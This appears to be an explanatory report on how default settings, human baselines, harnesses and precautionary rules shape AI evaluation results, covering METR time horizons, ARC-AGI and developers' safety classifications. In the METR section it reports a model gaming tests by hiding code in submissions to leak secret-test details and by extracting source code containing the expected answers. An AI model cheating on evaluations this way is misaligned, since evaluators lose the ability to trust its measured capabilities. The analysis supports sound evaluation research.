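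horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, where λ = 1 adds as much noise as the data already contain, and b is a number fitted for each model. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates the trend back to a hypothetical dataset with no errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, this shortened the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates a trend beyond the data. When Barry added about as much noise as the task lengths already contain, the results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For the most capable models, Barry estimates a reduction of around 30%, but it could be anything from zero to 60%.

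A simpler check was to cap every task length at 8 hours. This shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. A horizon can exceed the cap when a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, because its curve then reaches 50% at a length beyond them. Barry takes the result as a sign that the long horizons do not come from long tasks with wildly overestimated lengths. However, the cap does not correct smaller task lengths, such as a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours.

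### A fixed setting that flattened the curves

One number in METR's method was much closer to a default value than the task lengths were. Until 3 March 2026, the software that fitted the curves did not simply look for the values of h and β that best matched the data. It maximised

C · L − β²

where L measures how well the curve matches the passes and failures, and C was set to 10 for every model. The second term is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to stop a formula from following accidents in the data too closely. The larger C is, the less the penalty matters. At 10 it mattered enough to make every curve somewhat too flat, and METR describes it as a mistake.

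The penalty's effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. A strong model passes most of the suite, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve fitted to those successes falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the evidence is failures on tasks longer than its horizon, so the flatter curve reaches 50% at too short a task length. The penalty therefore exaggerated the progress from weak models to strong ones. It also generally lowered 80% horizons.

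METR corrected the mistake by raising C from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The old default favoured the developers of the strongest models, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. It was also harder to notice than a doubtful task length, because checking every human time in the suite would not have revealed it.

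Removing the penalty did not solve a related problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fit can account for those failures only by flattening the curve, which again lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. Barry showed this by changing the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the new record was better, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

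The choice of tasks matters at least as much. METR has published about 15% of the suite, so models could have been trained on those tasks. Excluding them barely changes most models' 50% horizons, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks about optimising code and training runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

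| Treatment of the Claude Opus 4.6 data | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Noise correction, one steepness β for all models | 7 h 51 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie within METR's own confidence interval for the model, which Lee (2026) reports as 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but every alternative in the table is lower than the headline figure. Before any noise correction, the version with one steepness for all models was the best of Barry's candidates at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed its advantage over METR's standard method.

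### When a model cheats

METR marks a passing attempt as a failure if reviewers confirm that the model cheated, either by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them.

This standing rule does supply a default value. When a model cheats on an attempt, METR cannot tell from that attempt whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so it enters a zero in place of a valid observation.

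The choice made little difference while cheating was rare. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had run on its standard harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

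| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standing rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The longest of the three figures is at least 24 times the shortest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated neither credits nor penalises it, but left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

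Counting cheating as failure probably understates a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task legitimately. This default is conservative when a developer claims that a model is capable, but not when a developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and time horizons are used in that argument. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect on the estimate, because it counts as success.

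METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It based this safety conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI ability, rather than on the 11.3 hours. This was sensible because the default was no longer harmless, but it made the conclusion depend partly on numbers from the company under evaluation. METR also warned that the prompts in its harness and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced fewer zeros.

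### Single values and the long-run trend

METR's main reply to doubts about its task lengths is that the trend matters more than any single value. Kwa argues that the important results were how fast horizons grow, doubling every six to seven months over the long run, and when they would reach a month of work if that growth continued. Both results are about the same whether GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

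The arithmetic supports him for errors that grow gradually. The suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Suppose the listed length is correct for the shortest tasks and double the correct length for the longest, with the error growing evenly in between on a logarithmic scale. The listed lengths would then span a factor of 20,000, which is only 7.5% more on that scale, and the doubling time would be about 7% too short.

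ErnestScribbler reached a similar result with METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Kwa also reports a caveat from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR's estimates for them are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Unlike the gradual error, this one begins at the lengths that only recent models can reach. Suppose a model's true horizon is 2 hours and its successor's, a year later, is 8 hours. That is two doublings, or one every six months. If METR has estimated the 8-hour tasks at 16 hours, it will measure three doublings, or one every four months. The trend up to that year would be accurate,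 but the apparent acceleration would come from the overestimates. Underestimates would likewise hide a real acceleration.

ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the estimated doubling time could change.

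The trend also changed when METR changed its tasks. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days under the old suite and every 131 days under *Time Horizon 1.1*, partly because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes this to new tasks of a slightly different kind, which it had added without a rigid selection rule. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models to calculate it. The reply about the trend is therefore strongest for the long run and weaker for the last two or three years, the period most people ask about.

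Even if human task times were measured perfectly, it would still be unclear how much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents. METR uses human time as a proxy for how hard a task is for an AI system, and Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' own results. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the relation between time and difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as task suites add longer tasks.

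METR has since added such tasks. It had warned on its web page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Others are open-ended and call for judgement, and for at least one of these METR compared the models with how well people did the task instead of how long they took.

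Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in *The Information* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand. They also concern task lengths for which human timings are hardest to get, so Cunningham's caveat applies more strongly to them than to the 2025 results.

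METR has also started to express results in money, which requires assuming an hourly wage for human work. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR put the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. METR based that figure on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, each 1% costs about $2,500, and the AI agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. If METR had assumed $100 an hour, the estimated cost of human work would have been a third lower, and any agent with a horizon above zero would have had a lower one for the same performance.

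## Human scores and test setups in ARC-AGI

METR compares AI models with people by measuring how long tasks take people. Many benchmarks make a simpler comparison by printing a human test score beside the models' scores. When that score is the same for every model, it is a default value. In ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, the comparison depends heavily on how the human score is defined and which harness the model uses. In September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

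François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by making all the objects fall down, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and very little knowledge, since Chollet wanted to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. A year later it replaced the puzzles with small video games in ARC-AGI-3.

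### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, its results table listed two human scores, 100% for "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average.

The human score is 100% because, before testing any models, ARC Prize excluded every puzzle that would have lowered it. It tried out candidate puzzles on about 400 members of the public, with nine or ten people attempting each one, and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts, the same number models get. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which summarises the technical report, explains that the two-person minimum was meant to ensure that people could solve every task.

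The 100% figure isn't any one person's score either. Participants attempted about 33 test grids each on average, while the set for scoring commercial models contains 120 tasks. The rule also keeps some puzzles that most people can't solve. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the puzzle stays.

The first ARC-AGI had a human score of 98%, from one person who attempted all 100 hidden tasks. The launch table for the second version lists a human score of 100%, which makes it look slightly easier for people, but the average scores in the same table, 64.2% for the first version and 60% for the second, make it look slightly harder. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that they made it harder on purpose.

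Reported averages for human scores also vary. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all candidate tasks, including rejected ones. For the final benchmark, they give averages of 66% of attempted grids and 75% when they first group the results by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the large and easier public training set raises the 75% figure. Its author read from a chart in the technical paper that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. That is 53% if nine people tried each task and 48% if ten did.

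Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The human score is 100% and the average is 60%, so a headline could truthfully call the model either worse than humans or better than the average participant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is below both of ARC Prize's launch figures but may be above the critic's average, depending on whether nine or ten people tried each task.

The human average probably understates what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones, as the LessWrong post points out. ARC Prize also counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so people who looked at a puzzle for longer than that and then moved on to an easier one lowered the average.

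But the 100% overstates it by much more, because it pools people who solved different puzzles. Pooling raises machines' scores too. In the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%, according to Chollet and colleagues. A leaderboard that pools people but lists each model separately makes the gap between people and models look wider.

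ARC Prize has a defensible reason for wanting the pooled figure. It looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and a model's failure on a puzzle is more interesting if ordinary people are known to have solved it. The two-person rule ensures that they have, though two successes in ten attempts is a low bar for "easy". A default of 100% is conservative for a developer who wants to claim human-level reasoning, but it is favourable to ARC Prize, whose benchmarks exist to measure the remaining gap between AI and people.

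### Two human baselines in ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must try them to find out what they do and how to win. ARC Prize again wanted proof that people could solve the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level on first seeing it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test.

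ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games. All ten people who played one of the games completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did. Adding up the published table gives 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%.

ARC Prize doesn't score models by the share of games they complete, however. It counts their actions on each level and compares the count with a second human baseline:

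level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model takes. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the total cannot exceed 100% however efficient the model is.

At first, h was the second-best player's action count on each level. ARC Prize switched to the median player's count after receiving nearly a million results from the public games, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action counts unattainable. This change and a slightly higher cap on each level's score together raised scores by about half a point for both people and models. The median excludes players who did not complete the level.

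A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means different things for people and models. The human score of 100% means that at least two players completed each game, while a model must complete every level of every game about as efficiently as the median successful player, or better. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the models' scale. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but its estimate is plausible because people completed 42% of their attempts and an unfinished game still earns partial credit.

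momom2, a commenter on LessWrong, accuses ARC Prize of designing the metric to guarantee high human scores and to punish anything less efficient, and says that it is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best humans. The first complaint is fair as far as the headline "100%" goes. The second goes too far now that h is a median, although squaring the ratio does push middling performance towards zero.

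### One model with two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize gave every model the same three-line prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure general ability and worried that outsiders would write software full of hints for the benchmark's games.

ARC Prize had evidence for the worry. It took harnesses that researchers had built around three public games and tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

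In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, OpenAI objected that the official set-up was holding its models back. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the official software discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, and some levels take a person 50 actions.

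OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Neither setting contains information about the games, so ARC Prize's evidence against tailored harnesses doesn't apply to them.

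In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its **Standard harness** uses the same minimal interface for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the developer's own tools for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

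| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results with each harness, but they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses are run at maximum effort, the scores differ by 36 points. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

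Retained reasoning may not fully explain the increase. With the effort set to none, a model should have little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the history, may explain much of that increase.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair way to compare models because every developer's model gets the same interface, so a higher score can't come from a better memory system that only one company built. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

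Ignoring the distinction produces bad comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7%, which is eight times Sol's score rather than nearly thirteen times.

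The same interface doesn't suit every model equally well. If one company trains its models to rely on earlier reasoning and another trains its models to write good notes, a harness that keeps only notes will favour the second company's models. A neutral harness is fair in that no model gets special treatment, but the ranking can still depend on which neutral harness the tester picked.

The Standard harness also matches the human test poorly. In its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to put people and AI through the same procedure. But people could remember their thinking from one move to the next, and the adapter is closer to that condition than the Standard harness is. ARC Prize itself uses an adapter run for its finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

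For anyone deciding whether to use Astra, the adapter score is more informative than the Standard one, because TNW reports that any developer can call the features behind it. Even a score of 99.9% doesn't guarantee similar results on other work, since these are closed games with fixed rules. If the average tester would also score about 48% on the hidden games, Astra's lower score already beats the average person's. That comparison is uncertain because OpenAI's 48% estimate covers the public games, and ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while the testing policy describes the public ones as harder.

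A less visible default is the limit on actions. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect negligible, because a model that slow would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But players must finish each level to reach the next. A model might need six times the human number of actions on the first of five levels and then match people on the other four. It would score about 94% for the game without the limit, but zero if the cut-off ends the game.

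ARC Prize now publishes both harness results and labels them. Other developers' tools can make a similar difference. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. TNW concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model.

Fixed test conditions can also inflate models' scores. Models receive the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, its prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers, but the model's reasoning named the right colours. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. Because the format had stayed the same for years, models could be trained on it, which probably inflated scores on a test of unfamiliar problems.

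### Baselines and settings in other studies

ARC Prize at least publishes enough information for critics to recalculate its human scores. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models, using a checklist they based on measurement research. They found that the methods were generally not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, including the common claim that a model is "superhuman". They recommend that researchers report who the participants were and how they were tested. These details distinguish ARC Prize's human score of 100% from its human score of 60%.

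The reporting of test settings is no better. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The audit started with 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574. An AI model read and classified the papers, and the two researchers checked its work mainly against other AI models because they couldn't afford human coders on that scale.

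They looked for three ways a paper can fall short of what its readers take it to be about. The paper's researchers may have tested an old model, tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was already out and the two were released within 90 days of each other, or not reported settings such as reasoning mode, tools and prompts.

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing. This gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

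Papers often omit reasoning settings. Of 524 full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. In the other 413, readers can't tell whether the model used reasoning or whether the researchers left the effort at its default. Only 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on. The omission matters because effort can change scores substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's Standard score was 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

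The usual error here makes AI look weaker than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests the small model GPT-4o mini without a reasoning mode, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes it. Understating a model's ability this way would be more dangerous in a safety test, where some evaluators add a fixed margin to allow for weak elicitation.

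If nine settings each leave a model with 95% of its ability, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 63% of its ability. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that the settings interact in practice, and the Astra results support this. Going from maximum to low effort lowered the model's score by 45 points with the Standard harness but by less than one point with the adapter, so no fixed correction for low effort could have been right in both cases.

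The audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion, because nobody reran the tests with better models or settings. Gringras and Salahshoor also had to assume a testing date for most of the sample, because only 18.4% of the full papers state one. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The assumed dates may not explain the whole difference, since researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a current model.

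## Safety classifications made without a decisive test

A developer who underestimates a model in a safety test may release it without the safeguards it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have rules to treat a model as if it had a dangerous ability when their tests don't settle whether it does.

These rules belong to each company's **safety framework**, a policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to the protections a model must have. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and guards its weights (the numbers that make up the model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. It becomes mandatory when a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical,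 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must also apply ASL-3 if it has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Both companies thus set their own thresholds and make the final decision, although outside specialists do some of the testing.

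The resulting classification works like a default value because a rule written in advance determines it when the evidence is inconclusive, although neither company calls it a default.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined that the model needed them. It was the first model to get those protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives several reasons for the decision. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it fundamentally different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted practice in running the protections before a model definitely required them.

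In the model's system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly enough on a rule-out test counts as below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and usually requires an expensive trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Doing well on those doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic can no longer call it safe, so it takes the precaution in such cases. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to safety plans still applies to models that do badly, because a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators elicited the model's full ability.

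Anthropic ran one trial with people. Groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk.

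Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. The data support that caution, because each average had a margin of 13 points, and moving both averages to the ends of their margins gives an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The upper line, a fivefold uplift, was less useful because with a control score of 25%, reaching it would have required a score of 125%.

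Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% to rule out danger and a score above 80% to rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model covered by the same system card, scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, both above the rule-out threshold. Anthropic still kept it at ASL-2, because its uplift in the planning trial was only 1.70 and Deloitte's specialists found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.

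The main assumption was that success in planning on paper indicates something about success in a laboratory, though Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, asked whether existing tests could support any conclusion about amateurs building weapons. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The precautionary classification was still in force four months later.

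### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, which OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this.

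The evidence on ChatGPT agent came from question sets and from experts who tried it. It scored below the median expert (42%) on correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) on questions about hands-on knowledge. On ten very hard biology questions, chosen so that literature searches would help, it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but it made errors that could delay a semi-experienced user by months.

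*ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post from a site that tracks developers' safety claims, judged the agent's performance similar to that of older models such as o3. OpenAI largely agreed, but argued that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High and that a series of improvements can cross a threshold even if each one looks minor. The argument has some merit, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could pass any threshold without noticing. Anthropic guards against this by measuring uplift relative to the tools people had in 2023, a baseline that doesn't rise with each new model.

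Under OpenAI's definition, a lower level would have required evidence that the system could not give a novice meaningful help. Such evidence becomes less likely with every release. OpenAI used nearly the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August. By February 2026, it was applying the biology safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it had applied them to the other models in the series. GPT-5.3-Codex still scored below the median expert on the protocol questions.

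GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming, was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and there the rule was more explicit. High means that a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that a model must pass before it can count as High:

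| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Find hidden text by breaking into a system | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit real flaws in web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out attacks across a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

Passing all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient", since the simulated networks lack active defenders and the puzzles have attack paths written in advance. OpenAI assumed the capabilities the tests could not measure, so a model that passes all three gets the High safeguards.

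Failing any one test would have kept GPT-5.3-Codex out of the High class. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High two months earlier, and later explained that it was not consistent enough. If that judgment was based on CVE-Bench, the threshold lies between the two models' scores of 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so the models differed by about three attempts out of 102. In tests by an outside firm, Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and did slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

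Two scoring conventions also made the higher classification more likely. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass more often than not. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts refusals as successes. METR, by contrast, scores cheating as failure. Both organisations have to fill in a missing observation, but OpenAI's choice is the conservative one for a safety decision.

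### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the only case in which evidence replaced the precautionary classification. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, which it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

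OpenAI based the August announcement on preliminary evaluations and expert judgement. Because a Critical classification requires safeguards during development, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it was used as an agent, including during training.

Further testing showed that Astra did not belong at High, where GPT-5.6 Sol had been placed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also took over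 a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI then dropped "cannot rule out" and designated Astra as Critical. The new classification still involves some inference, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples concern only a few. But it is based on attacks the model carried out, and the August announcement did not report any.

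### When a precaution is worth its cost

None of these documents contains a formula, but the reasoning behind them amounts to a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous capability, L the expected loss if it does and the developer leaves it unprotected, and C the cost of the safeguards. The developer should apply the safeguards when

p · L > C

With the invented values p = 0.02, L = 100 and C = 1, the expected loss is 2, twice the cost of the safeguards, so they are worth having even though the model is 98% likely to lack the capability. The break-even chance is C/L, or 1%. To lift the classification, the developer therefore has to show that the chance of danger is below 1%, not just that the model is probably harmless.

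Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He was not certain that the model posed a severe risk, but Anthropic could not rule out that it would help a novice terrorist build a much more destructive weapon. Because the potential loss is so large, even a small probability of it is enough to justify the safeguards.

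A negative test result lowers p, but by how much depends on how good the test is. Suppose a test detects the capability with probability d when it is present, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the capability is

p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 0.95(1 − p)]

If the probability starts at 2%, a negative result lowers it to a p′ below 1% only if the test's sensitivity, d, is at least about 53%. If the test is less sensitive, the safeguards can still be justified after a negative result.

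The rule also assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevented only 40% of it, their expected benefit would be 0.8, less than their cost, and the developer would do better to find stronger ones or withhold the model. The developer and its customers pay C while the public bears most of L, so a company that counted only its own losses would apply safeguards too rarely. Nobody has measured p or L for any of these models.

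### A laboratory trial with novices

The biology classifications rest on the possibility that AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

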